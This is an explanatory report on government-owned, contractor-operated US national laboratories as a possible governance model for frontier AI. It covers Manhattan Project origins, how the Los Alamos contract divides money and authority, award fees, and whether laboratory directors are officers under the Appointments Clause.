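# Government-owned, contractor-operated national laboratories as a governance model for frontier AI

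## What a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory is and where it came from

In a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, or GOCO, the government owns the land, buildings and equipment, and an outside organisation runs the research. This organisation, known as the operator, is a company, university or nonprofit that employs the scientists and managers and works under a long contract. The United States has run most of its national laboratories this way since the Second World War. The best known is Los Alamos in New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs and still works on nuclear weapons.

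Some people now want the United States to put some or all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, under a similar arrangement. Much of the value of such a model lies in its weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Most of the people who can build these models work for private companies, much as the people who could build a bomb in 1942 worked for universities and industrial firms. A government worried about the technology may therefore like an arrangement that gives it control without having to hire the researchers itself. The laboratories also already have large computers and are getting more. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, plans two new supercomputers for Los Alamos. It has also announced a proposed partnership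 with private firms to build a one-gigawatt data center with its own power generation. But unlike the wartime contractors, which had no bomb plants of their own to give up, AI companies already own data centers and weights.

### Who owns, who employs, who pays, who decides

A government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory differs from other arrangements for government research in who owns the site, who employs the staff, who pays, and who sets the mission. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, is an example. The United States owns it, and a company called Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC manages and operates it, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *FY 2026 Strategic Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan*. The company employs the staff. The Department of Energy funds the laboratory and decides which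 programmes it pursues, and the company decides, within limits, how to carry them out.

| Arrangement | Who owns the site | Who employs the staff | Who pays | Who sets the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOCO laboratory | The government | The operator | The government | The government |
| Federal laboratory with civil servants | The government | The government | The government | The government |
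| Private company selling to the government | The company | The company | Its customers, including the government | The company |
| Government corporation | The corporation, which the government owns | The corporation | Customers, Congress or both | Congress, in the corporation's charter |

On these four questions, a GOCO differs from an ordinary federal laboratory only in who employs the staff. The difference matters because it puts most of the workforce outside the civil service. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025), the department employs about 14,000 people itself, and its operators employ about 100,000.

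A laboratory operator differs even more from a private supplier. An aircraft maker builds planes in its own factory, sells them to several customers and can stop when it likes. A laboratory operator works in government-owned buildings and can take outside work only where its contract allows. The Department of Energy generally requires the operator to be a separate subsidiary that exists only to run the one site, and requires its parent companies to guarantee its performance. If the department replaces the operator, most of the workforce stays and gets a new employer.

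In a government corporation, by contrast, the government owns both the plant and the organisation that runs it, so no outside company is the operator. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal electricity producer, is an example.

Two official labels overlap with GOCO. One is the management and operating contract, a form that only the Department of Energy uses. It covers running a whole government-owned site over many years. Federal procurement rules reserve it for work that must use sites the government owns or controls, needs an unusually close relationship between government and contractor on matters such as safety and security, is largely separate from the contractor's other business, and is closely tied to the agency's mission and likely to continue for a long time. The head of the agency must also personally decide, in writing, that such a contract is appropriate.

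The other label is federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which means a research body that a federal agency funds and an outside organisation runs under special procurement rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2020) treats these centers as a special type of GOCO. The Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* defines them more loosely, by federal funding, private operation and a long-term need that the government cannot meet as well in other ways. It counts 39 such centers across the government, 16 of them the department's own.

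### The wartime contracts

The arrangement began with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, which the Army's Corps of Engineers ran from 1942. According to the Department of Energy's guide, the federal government lacked the necessary expertise in physics, manufacturing and engineering, so the Corps managed the project and drew on universities for scientists and industry for builders.

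*GOCO History in DOE*, by W. Kenneth Davis, gives a reason why the Army left these people on other organisations' payrolls. Davis, who directed reactor development for the government in the 1950s and was Deputy Secretary of Energy in the early 1980s, thought that even in wartime it would have been nearly impossible to recruit the right managers, scientists and engineers if they had been forced to become government employees, and that trying would have slowed everything down. Nobody can check his judgement, because the Army never tried the alternative, but people have given the same reason for the arrangement ever since.

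On 1 January 1943 the Army chose the University of California to operate Los Alamos, and it soon drew up a nonprofit contract with the university. The university knew little about the laboratory's purpose. According to *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory's wartime years, Army planners had first thought that 30 scientists would be enough, but by December 1942 they were ordering temporary housing for about 300 people. The government owned the site, buildings and equipment, and the university provided the employees and managers. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage* identifies this split as the birth of a new model for managing research laboratories.

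A bomb also needed either plutonium or enriched uranium, and producing those was a job for industry. For plutonium the Army wanted DuPont, the chemical company. General Leslie Groves began trying to recruit the firm soon after he took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, and he appealed to its patriotism. DuPont's managers were reluctant but did not refuse. They pointed out that nobody yet knew whether a nuclear chain reaction would work, and told the Army that mass production of plutonium by 1945 was an unlikely best case (Department of Energy, 2010). Groves gave them the job anyway. The result was the Hanford plant in Washington State, with three reactors, a factory for uranium fuel and two huge plants for extracting the plutonium. *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* stresses in its summary how reluctant the company remained.

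DuPont wanted no profit and no patents, and the lawyers included a fee of one dollar only because the contract needed one. The government covered all the costs. It also took responsibility for the unusual hazards of the work, and President Roosevelt initialled a letter saying so, according to a passage from Groves's memoir in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*. DuPont waited years for its dollar because the government was slow to close the contract. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that within weeks of being paid, DuPont announced it would build a plant for the hydrogen bomb on the same terms. General Electric was by then running Hanford.

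The Army put uranium enrichment at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where it had cleared some 59,000 acres. Union Carbide ran the K-25 plant, which separated uranium by forcing it through porous barriers as a gas. The Tennessee Eastman Corporation ran Y-12, which separated it with giant magnets. Y-12 illustrates how the Army divided the work. Stone & Webster, an engineering firm, designed and built the plant. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at the University of California supplied the experimental data, Westinghouse and others made the equipment, and Tennessee Eastman operated the plant. Groves set the deadlines, which stunned the contractors. In January 1943, while the design of the separation tanks was still changing, he demanded the first 96 by July and 500 by the end of the year. But he left real engineering decisions to others. Tennessee Eastman chose the layout of the plant's second stage, two rectangular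 tracks of 36 tanks each, partly because it would be simpler to maintain, and Lawrence's team had to work around that choice.

The contracts probably helped the Manhattan Project succeed, above all with recruitment and speed. But nobody can tell how much they helped from a single project that had so many other advantages. The Department of Energy credits the project's success to its heavy reliance on industry and universities, and treats that success as proof that the contract was wise, yet the department's own history of the project gives at least as much weight to other causes. The Army spent about $2.2 billion and skipped the pilot plants that any manufacturer would normally have built first. Because the work was secret and had the President's backing, Groves could make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics.

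### From the Army to the Department of Energy

After the war, Congress argued at length about who should control the bomb, then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission took over the Army's plants and laboratories in 1947. The Act gave the government a monopoly on producing fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need, and some senators found that hard to reconcile with free enterprise. As a compromise, Congress allowed management contracts, which the Senate committee's report described as a way to gain "the full advantage of the skill and experience of American industry". The Department of Energy's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* misattributes those words to the legislation itself. The Commission chose to keep the contract arrangement.

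In 1951 the Commission compared its dealings with its operators to those between an industrial company and its branch offices, and set out the principles on which they rested:

- The Commission was responsible under the law for the atomic energy programme.
- The operator was an established organisation with proven technical and administrative ability.
- The Commission had to have full access to information about the work, and as much power to supervise it as it found necessary.
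- The operator was to use its own initiative and ingenuity as fully as the law allowed.

A government that supervises as much as it finds necessary can easily leave an operator with very little initiative, but if it holds back to protect that initiative, it may discover problems too late. The Commission's principles contained no rule for choosing between the two. Complaints have tended to be about too little supervision. Since the late 1980s, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has criticised the Department of Energy for failing to hold its operators accountable.

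The Commission soon added more laboratories. Brookhaven, on Long Island, was operating within a year of the first meeting of the universities that wanted it. Davis credits the physicist Norman Ramsey with the name "national laboratory", which Ramsey thought would appeal more to the scientists he hoped to attract. Sandia, in Albuquerque, began as a branch of Los Alamos that turned weapon designs into usable weapons. The University of California declined to keep running Sandia, so Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the Bell telephone company, took over in 1949. Livermore opened in 1952 as a second weapons design laboratory, also run by the University of California.

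The agency in charge has changed several times since. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, giving regulation of civilian nuclear power to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons production to the Energy Research and Development Administration. The latter became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. In 1999, after a scandal over security at the weapons laboratories, Congress created NNSA inside the department to run the nuclear weapons programme. The operating contracts continued through all these changes. The department takes this as a sign that Congress understands how much depends on the contracts, but it is equally possible that nobody in Congress wanted to take on replacing them.

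The department and its predecessor also used the contract outside nuclear work, for a solar energy institute in Colorado, government oilfields, the Strategic Petroleum Reserve and a giant particle accelerator that Congress cancelled soon after construction began. The department stopped using it at old weapons plants that had closed and only needed cleanup, because officials judged that a job with an end point needed a different kind of contract. A review cut the number of management and operating contracts from about 52 to 29, and the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) now lists 24. Sixteen of those are for national laboratories, and the rest cover weapons plants, the petroleum reserve, a nuclear waste repository and similar sites.

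### The laboratories today

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. One of the department's offices oversees each laboratory, and the Office of Science oversees ten of them, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories*. Contractors operate 16 of the 17. The government both owns and operates the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL), though its workforce of about 1,500 includes support contractors as well as federal employees (NETL, 2026). NETL works on fossil fuels, critical minerals and geothermal energy.

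Sandia National Laboratories argues that working for a contractor largely shields its scientists from political pressure and so lets them speak as "honest brokers". But *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory*, which Brian Anderson wrote as NETL's director, lists being an "honest broker" among the advantages of government operation. Neither offers evidence, and each has an obvious interest in defending its own model. It is therefore not safe to assume that scientists give more independent advice simply because a contractor employs them.

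The operators are a small and fairly stable group. Battelle Memorial Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in Ohio, runs seven of the 16 laboratories, alone or with partners, and is a subcontractor to the operator of an eighth, Livermore (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). Universities run several others alone. Stanford has held the contract for its accelerator laboratory since 1962 and has never had to compete for it again. In July 2026 the department signed a new five-year contract with the University of Chicago's company at Argonne, near Chicago (Bennet, 2026, *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*).

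Large engineering and defence firms have a bigger part in the three weapons laboratories. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone for six decades. After repeated security and safety lapses, it kept the contract in December 2005 only by teaming up with the engineering company Bechtel against a rival bid from Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos*. Triad National Security, LLC, which belongs to Battelle, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System, has run the laboratory since November 2018 under a contract that lasts until October 2028.

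Livermore's operator is made up of Bechtel, the University of California and two nuclear contractors, BWXT and Amentum. NNSA's *National Nuclear Security Administration System of Management and Operating Contracts* lists the Livermore contract as ending in September 2031, after an extension that the department's July 2026 list does not yet include. Sandia's operator, National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, is a wholly owned subsidiary of Honeywell. Its contract ends in April 2027.

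The operator employs each laboratory's director. At Los Alamos, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory, Thom Mason is both the director and the president and chief executive of Triad, the private company that operates the laboratory and pays him. He used both titles in a statement, published by the laboratory, telling staff that Triad's contract had been extended.

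## How the contract divides money, work and authority

Triad runs Los Alamos under NNSA's *Solicitation, Offer and Award*, a contract that illustrates how the arrangement works. NNSA awarded it in June 2018 and had changed it more than 200 times by January 2026, mostly to add money.

### Permission to use the contract

An agency needs authority from Congress to use a management and operating contract. The California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Department of Defense, but both work under other kinds of contract. Officials at the two agencies told the Government Accountability Office that they lack the authority to use the Department of Energy's form (*Actions Needed to Strengthen Acquisition Planning for Management and Operating Contracts*, 2016). An AI laboratory under the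 Department of Energy could therefore use the existing form, but one under another department, such as Commerce, would probably need a new law or a different contract.

Subpart 17.6 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general procurement rules, also bars an operator's employees from supervising federal employees or deciding basic government policy. The Department of Energy adds its own procurement rules on how it chooses, pays and supervises operators.

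Los Alamos is also an FFRDC, so section 35.017 of the regulation applies to it. That section gives a center more access to sensitive government data, and to other companies' confidential data, than an ordinary contractor gets. In return, the operator must stay free of conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to the agency. The agency must review whether it still needs the center before renewing the agreement, which can last at most five years at a time. The Los Alamos contract requires Triad to follow these rules.

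### Choosing the operator and the director

NNSA invited bids for Los Alamos in October 2017 and received four that met its requirements. One losing team paired the University of Texas with industrial partners, and another consisted of Jacobs Engineering and BWX Technologies. NNSA did not publish its reasons when it chose Triad, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 22 No. 27*. Triad then had four months and a fixed $12.4 million to prepare to take over.

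Each of Triad's three parent institutions is liable for the whole contract, so the government could pursue Texas A&M alone for a failure by all three. Triad cannot replace a parent without NNSA's written approval.

The operator chooses the laboratory director, but the government has some influence over the choice. An appendix to the contract lists the director among the "key personnel", and NNSA (2025) amended that list in February 2025. Only a contracting officer, a federal official with the power to sign contracts for the government, can amend the list. If Triad moves its director without permission in the first three years of the contract, or within three years of appointing a replacement, it forfeits three years of the salary, bonuses and relocation costs that the government would have reimbursed for the post.

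The government can also force a director out. The Department of Energy's standard clause on the operator's organisation lets a contracting officer, with the Secretary of Energy's approval, demand the removal of an employee whom the department considers incompetent, careless or harmful to its mission. The standard clause also covers the operator's most senior person when the operator's performance has been seriously deficient. The Los Alamos contract includes a modified version of the clause. The financial penalty for replacing a director does not apply to removals under this clause.

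So NNSA can refuse a candidate for director and insist that a failing director leave, but it cannot appoint one itself. It also reimburses the director's pay only up to a government-wide cap for contractors' executives. Under the contract, Triad's employees are not government employees, but that does not settle whether the director is an officer of the United States in the constitutional sense.

### Assigning the work and paying for it

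The contract describes the laboratory's work only in broad terms. The department sets out the details in written work authorisations, which it issues as Congress provides money. Department officials told GAO that they could quickly add or change work this way, sometimes within weeks. An ordinary contract would usually have to be renegotiated.

Other agencies can send work to Los Alamos through what the department calls Strategic Partnership Projects. NNSA estimated that these would cost $355 million in fiscal year 2025.

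NNSA can also give any task at Los Alamos to another contractor or to federal employees, and Triad must let them onto the site and cooperate with them. A contracting officer can order Triad to stop any part of its work for 90 days. If there is imminent danger, any federal or Triad employee can tell Triad to stop work immediately. NNSA decides how closely to supervise Triad, and the contract gives NNSA staff complete access to the laboratory's buildings, information and people.

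That leaves Triad to hire and train staff, organise research and run the site. The contract gives the laboratory's scientists the right to publish and to take part in open debate, subject to the rules on classified and confidential information.

Triad pays the laboratory's bills from a special bank account, rather than using its own money and claiming it back later. When it writes a cheque, the Treasury covers it overnight, as the Department of Energy explains. Triad normally has to meet its parents' head-office expenses, executive pay above the cap, and most meals and catering itself. It may not spend contract money on lobbying Congress for legislation or funds. The department's Inspector General audits the accounts, but each operator must also run an internal audit office, which does some of the essential checking.

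An operator therefore risks very little of its own money. It also does not keep any money it saves, although cost control counts towards its performance rating.

### How safety and security orders become binding

The Department of Energy manages much of its work through numbered orders, or directives, on matters such as nuclear safety and large construction projects. To bind an operator to an order, officials write the operator's duties into an attachment called a Contractor Requirements Document and add the order to a list in the contract. The duties then become terms of the contract, so an operator that ignores them is in breach. In July 2025 NNSA replaced the whole list in the Los Alamos contract (NNSA, 2025).

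Order 425.1, for example, covers the checks required before certain nuclear operations start. In its latest review of Triad, NNSA criticised the company for sometimes starting these operations late.

The operator has limited ability to resist government requirements. A contracting officer can change many of the contract's clauses without Triad's consent when laws, regulations or policies change. The government reimburses the allowable cost of complying, but Triad cannot demand a larger fee. Triad can propose a commercial standard that it thinks would work better than an order, but it needs NNSA's approval before using it. NNSA can later withdraw that approval and reinstate the order. Laws and regulations still apply whether or not NNSA approves a substitute.

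This is one of the more useful parts of the arrangement for AI, because an agency could put rules for guarding model weights on such a list and make them binding without waiting for Congress or a formal regulation. But the rules would bind only organisations that held the contract, so a company that built the same kind of model in its own data center could ignore them.

### The yearly rating and the fee

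NNSA pays Triad a fixed fee in monthly instalments regardless of the yearly rating, and an award fee that depends on that rating.

Before each fiscal year, NNSA draws up a plan of what it expects from Triad. It tries to reach agreement with Triad on the plan but can impose it if they disagree. The plan for fiscal 2025 set six goals and attached part of the award fee to each (NNSA 2024). During the year, NNSA gave Triad feedback twice, and Triad could submit a self-assessment. A senior NNSA official alone then decided the award fee. A score of 91% or more counts as Excellent, and 76% to 90% as Very Good.

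NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) gave Triad 89%, or Very Good, for fiscal 2025. The last column below shows the fee available for each goal multiplied by Triad's score.

| Goal | Share of award fee | Available | Score | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 35% | $10.0m | 90% | $9.0m |
| Global nuclear security | 10% | $2.8m | 93% | $2.6m |
| Science and technology | 10% | $2.8m | 98% | $2.8m |
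| Safety, security and support services | 15% | $4.3m | 85% | $3.6m |
| Construction and infrastructure | 15% | $4.3m | 75% | $3.2m |
| Leadership | 15% | $4.3m | 93% | $4.0m |
| **Total** | **100%** | **$28.5m** | **89%** | **$25.2m** |

Safety and security share a single goal, worth 15% of the award fee, with finance, legal work, computing, purchasing and other services. The plan allows NNSA to limit Triad's ratings after a significant safety or security event, and a bad failure under any goal can lower the overall score. But in a year without such an event, mediocre safety costs the operator little. In fiscal 2025 NNSA found that workers across the site were not following safety programmes consistently, and that weak procedures for cutting off power before maintenance had led to electric shocks. Triad still earned 85% of the money for that goal. NNSA also complained that Triad had been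 slow to tell NNSA's local staff about drone incursions and an impaired security officer, but it counted this under leadership, which it rated Excellent.

The total fee is small compared with the laboratory's funding. For fiscal 2025, the contract set a fixed fee of $22.3 million for the department's own work and $3.6 million for other agencies' projects. With the award fee, Triad could earn at most $54.3 million, and its rating implies that it earned about $51.1 million. The year before, it earned $50.4 million out of a possible $52.9 million, according to *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination* (Robbins, 2024).

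Over those two fiscal years NNSA added about $10.5 billion to the contract, or roughly $5.2 billion a year. That is a measure of money committed rather than money spent, but the two should be close over time. On this basis:

- The fee that Triad earned in fiscal 2025 was about 1% of the laboratory's yearly funding.
- The award fee, the part that depended on the rating, was about 0.5%.
- The money that Triad lost through its rating, about $3.3 million, was about 0.06%.

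These figures leave out any separate fees on construction projects above $50 million, for which NNSA and Triad agree terms one by one.

The fee was supposed to be a larger share of the laboratory's funding. When NNSA awarded the contract, it fixed the yearly fee for its own work, assuming that work would cost about $2.2 billion in fiscal 2025. Even with other agencies' projects included, the estimated total is only about half of what the laboratory now receives. Triad runs a much bigger operation than the one it bid for, but still gets the fee it was originally promised for its work for the department.

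The ratings also vary little. From its second year to fiscal 2025, Triad earned between 87% and 91% of the award fee every year, a range worth about $1 million. Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025* lists scores of 91% or 92% for six other NNSA sites, so Triad's 89% was the lowest of the seven percentages it gives. The scores are probably this close because NNSA rarely uses most of the scale, though the operators may all be about equally good.

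Operators still care about the fee, because they invest almost nothing and so even a fee of 1% is a good return. Ratings also go into a government database of contractors' past performance, where a poor record can hurt a company's later bids. For serious failures, NNSA has harsher penalties than a low score. But in an ordinary year, little money depends on good behaviour.

### Extending the contract or opening it to competition

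Triad's contract had a base period of five years, which NNSA alone could extend by up to five more, one year at a time, taking account of Triad's performance. In late 2022 NNSA added all five years at once, as GovConWire's *NNSA Extends Triad National Security’s Los Alamos Lab O&M Contract Period* (2022) reported. This made planning easier for the laboratory, but NNSA could no longer use each yearly extension to reward good work. It can still terminate the contract.

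Some laboratory contracts instead offer an "award term", extra years that the operator earns by meeting set standards. The Department of Energy allows award terms only at laboratories, and only with a senior procurement official's approval. A commission that advised the department suggested that outstanding operators might earn extensions up to a total of 20 years in most cases.

The rules generally favour keeping an operator. An agency usually replaces one only if it expects a meaningful improvement in performance or cost. In 2016 GAO examined how the department made these decisions for all 22 of its management and operating contracts. The contracts accounted for almost $19 billion in fiscal 2015, nearly three-quarters of the department's spending. About half of that money went through contracts the department had awarded without competition or after receiving only one bid.

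Department officials told GAO they used this form of contract mainly because it suited their complex and unusual missions and needed fewer federal staff to manage than other contracts would. But GAO found that the department had seldom checked whether something else would work better. In its planning documents for 16 of the 22 contracts, the department considered only whether to extend the existing contract or hold a competition for a similar one. Those 16 covered about $13.9 billion of spending in fiscal 2015. For the other six, it considered wider options, such as giving some of a site's activities to separate contractors.

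GAO objected that the department could not know whether the contracts were the best choice, because it had neither compared them properly with the alternatives nor studied the sites where it had already tried some of those alternatives. GAO recommended that the department do both, and the department generally agreed. GAO did not conclude that the contracts were a bad choice.

In July 2017 the Department of Energy introduced a procedure that addresses the second recommendation. An office that tries an alternative to a single site-wide contract must report the effects on cost, performance and accountability within three years of the award. People planning later contracts are supposed to consider the results. The procedure was still in the department's December 2025 guide. The procedure is sensible, but it produces evidence only when an office chooses to try an alternative.

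Contractors do still compete to run these sites. Exchange Monitor reported that NNSA has invited bids to run its Savannah River Site in South Carolina from 2027. But choosing among bidders does not test whether the site needs this kind of contract.

### What passes to the next operator

When an operator loses a contract, it leaves almost everything behind. The government owns the site, the equipment and most of the records the operator creates while doing the work, including the financial accounts. The operator owns some records, including personnel files, purchasing files and the papers of its own board. If Triad uses one of its parents' computer systems, it must make sure that a successor could take over the data.

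Before 1980, the government usually owned inventions that contractors made with its money. The Bayh-Dole Act, passed that year, let universities, nonprofits and small businesses claim ownership, but allowed the Department of Energy to keep inventions from its weapons and naval propulsion programmes. The Los Alamos contract treats Triad as a for-profit contractor, even though two university systems and a nonprofit own it. Under one clause, the department waives its claim to some inventions so that Triad can own and license them. The government normally keeps the right to use these inventions free of charge.

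Subcontracts, leases, permits and continuing lawsuits also pass to the new operator if the contracting officer directs it. The old operator remains liable for costs the government had refused to cover. Existing management systems stay in force until the new operator replaces them, and some of those changes need NNSA's approval.

Most of the staff stay too when the operator changes, and the department oversees their pensions and retirement medical plans so that the change does not disrupt them. This continuity makes it practical to replace an operator, since the government could hardly dismiss Triad if the people who understand plutonium left with it. It also means that a new operator inherits the workforce's habits.

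## Whether a laboratory director holds an office established by law

Under Triad's contract, the director of Los Alamos is not a government employee. The post may still be a federal office under the Constitution, because Congress and the agencies cannot settle that question just by choosing a label. If it is a federal office, Triad has no power to fill it.

A laboratory director probably does not hold an office established by law, mainly because the director's decisions do not legally bind the public or the government. But Congress has written duties for the weapons laboratory directors into federal law, so those directors are harder to classify than an ordinary contractor's managers.

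### The Appointments Clause

The Appointments Clause, in Article II of the Constitution, controls who may appoint "Officers of the United States". The President nominates and appoints them with the Senate's consent. Congress may by law let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers, whose work a higher officer directs and supervises. Nobody else may appoint an officer. Most people who work for the government are employees rather than officers, and the clause does not apply to them.

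The Appointments Clause helps the public see who is responsible for a bad appointment. It also reflects the founders' resentment of the British Crown's power to create jobs and fill them. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the rest of the executive branch on the law. Its *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007) quotes the Declaration of Independence, which accused George III of sending "Swarms of Officers to harass our People".

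NNSA can veto Triad's candidate for director, but a veto is not an appointment, and the contracting officer who exercises it is not the head of a department. The arrangement is therefore lawful only if the director is not an officer of the United States.

The Supreme Court's two-part test in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) requires an officer to occupy a "continuing" position established by law and to exercise significant authority under the laws of the United States. The Court held that administrative law judges at the Securities and Exchange Commission were officers. The judges had career appointments, and a statute set out their duties, salary and means of appointment. They issued decisions containing factual findings, legal conclusions and remedies.

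Everyone in *Lucia* agreed that the judges worked for the federal government, so the Court did not have to consider people outside it. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025) rewords the first part of the test to address them, requiring that the position be continuing and also "part of the federal government for constitutional purposes".

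### What has made a position an office

The oldest leading case, *United States v. Maurice* (1823), is also one of the most relevant to contractors. Chief Justice John Marshall, sitting as a circuit judge in Virginia, considered whether the Army's "agent of fortifications", who bought supplies and paid out money for building forts, held an office. Marshall accepted that a man could work for the government under a contract without becoming an officer. But he held that this post was an office, because its duties were important and would continue "though the person be changed". A cabinet member had appointed the agent without the President and Senate, so the appointment was invalid. The Office of Legal Counsel also reads Marshall as saying that hiring someone by contract to perform the duties of an office would violate the Appointments Clause.

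*United States v. Hartwell* (1867) concerned a Treasury clerk in Boston charged with embezzlement. The Supreme Court said that an office involves "tenure, duration, emolument [pay], and duties". The clerk met this description. The head of a department had appointed him, the law fixed his pay, his superior could decide his duties, and he would have kept his job if his superior had left. The Court contrasted an office with a government contract, which it described as limited in duration and specific in its aims, with terms that neither side could change alone.

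People who do occasional work for the government have generally fallen outside the Appointments Clause. In *United States v. Germaine* (1879), the Court held that a surgeon who examined pensioners when the Commissioner of Pensions asked him to, for a fee each time, was not an officer because his duties were "occasional and intermittent". The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026) pairs this case with *Auffmordt v. Hedden* (1890), about a merchant who helped customs officials revalue one importer's goods. The merchant was not an officer either, even though his valuation could be final and binding, because his role ended with that dispute.

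*Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) concerned the other half of the test, the amount of authority. Congressional officials had chosen four of the six voting members of the Federal Election Commission. The Supreme Court ruled that such a commission could still investigate elections and gather and publish information about them, because Congress could have given that work to one of its own committees. But only properly appointed officers could make rules, issue advisory opinions, decide who was eligible for public funds, or sue to enforce election law.

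An official can be an officer without having authority to make final decisions. In *Freytag v. Commissioner* (1991), the Supreme Court held that special trial judges of the Tax Court were officers even though they could not enter the final decision in some cases. These judges took testimony, ran trials, ruled on evidence and enforced orders to disclose documents. The Court contrasted them with special masters, whom courts hire for particular cases and whose duties are not set by statute.

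None of these cases involved an employee of a private company that ran a government site. A court would have to decide how to apply the test from these cases to a laboratory director.

### Three opinions from the Justice Department

The Office of Legal Counsel has addressed the clause at length three times since 1996. The executive branch generally treats the Office's formal opinions as binding, but courts and Congress do not have to follow them.

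The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Constitutional Separation of Powers Between the President and Congress* (1996) concluded that a person is an officer under the Appointments Clause only if they hold a position of employment within the federal government that carries significant authority. Independent contractors are not officers, however much authority they have, because they do not hold a position of employment. The Office also withdrew some earlier opinions that had applied the clause to anyone with significant federal authority, including private citizens who sue over fraud on the government's behalf. On the 1996 view, a director who works for a private operator is almost automatically outside the clause.

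When the Office of Legal Counsel formally published the 1996 opinion in 2002, it warned that parts of the opinion might no longer be adequate as advice. In 2007 the Office rejected the idea that an officer must be a federal employee. It asked instead whether a position was continuing and carried "delegated sovereign authority", which it defined as power that the government lawfully confers to bind other people, or the government itself, for the public benefit.

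Under the 2007 opinion, being a contractor does not by itself exempt a person from the Appointments Clause. Most contractors fall outside the clause because they supply goods or services and have no governmental power. Some help the government with its own functions, but their work usually has no legal effect until an official approves it.

The Office found support for this in early American practice. In 1806 Representative John Randolph proposed that the House treat government contractors as officers, which would have barred them from sitting in Congress. One member pointed out that the proposal would cover a man who sold the House "paper and quills", and the House overwhelmingly rejected it. In 1822 Maine's highest court concluded that an agent who looked after timber on public land was not an officer, comparing him to the state printer or a builder of a state prison.

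But the Office also wanted to prevent evasion. If contractor status were enough to avoid the appointment requirements, it argued, Congress could pay a contractor to supervise the Justice Department and then claim that there was no Attorney General to appoint.

In January 2025 the Office of Legal Counsel tried to reconcile its two earlier opinions, which it called largely consistent. It concluded that the Appointments Clause applies only to positions within the federal government, whatever label Congress gives them. Whether a position at a company meets that test can depend on whether the company itself counts as part of the government. People outside the government are instead limited by the private nondelegation doctrine, which allows private parties to help carry out federal law only under the authority of federal officials. The Office also explained that by "delegated sovereign authority"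 it had meant significant authority, so minor government power would not make someone an officer.

This reconciliation is not entirely convincing, because in 2007 the Office said plainly that its earlier focus on employment was an error. The three opinions lead to the same result for ordinary contractors, but they can lead to different results for a contractor's employee who has lasting power to bind the public.

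| Opinion | What makes a position an office | A contractor's employee with lasting, significant power to bind the public |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Federal employment and significant authority | Not an officer, unless the job is really federal employment |
| 2007 | A continuing position with delegated sovereign authority | An officer |
| 2025 | A continuing position within the government and significant authority | An officer only if the position is part of the government |

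The 2025 opinion appears to still stand. The Office of Legal Counsel issued it on 16 January 2025, four days before the start of a new administration that could have withdrawn it. The Office still included it in its published list in March 2026. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service cited it as the Office's more recent view, without mentioning a withdrawal.

### What "established by Law" means

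The Constitution says that offices it does not itself provide for "shall be established by Law". This gives Congress, rather than the President, the main power to create them. It is much less clear what Congress must do for an office to count as established.

In a 2025 footnote, the Office of Legal Counsel declined to discuss the phrase further, explaining that the Supreme Court had not focused on it apart from a passing statement in *Lucia*, and referred readers to its own earlier writings. In the main one, from 2007, it had argued that a position qualifies if the law gives it continuing authority of its own, even if Congress did not create something called an "office". Under that test, a post that exists only to assist someone else who holds legal authority does not qualify.

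According to the Congressional Research Service, courts usually accept that a position is established by law when a statute sets out its duties, salary and means of appointment. They disagree about positions that lack some of these features. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that certain immigration officials who issued removal orders did not hold a continuing position established by law, partly because no statute set out their duties, salary or means of appointment. Other courts have accepted positions that an agency created by regulation, as long as a statute gave the agency power to create them.

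The case of the U.S. Center for SafeSport, which handles complaints of abuse in Olympic sports, is a closer comparison to the laboratories because the Center is also outside the ordinary federal bureaucracy. In January 2025 a federal court in Virginia held that the Center's directors did not hold positions established by law, because the relevant statute did not mention the board. An appeals court heard arguments in the case that December. The same reasoning would apply less easily to laboratory directors, because Congress has mentioned them repeatedly.

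Some judges worry that a strict reading of the Appointments Clause would let the government evade it. In 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. remarked that it would be odd if the clause did not cover people with significant authority merely because nobody had formally created their positions. The government later argued that the clause did not apply to Elon Musk's role in the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, because Congress had given him no office with formal powers. Two trial judges rejected that argument, and the litigation was continuing in May 2026.

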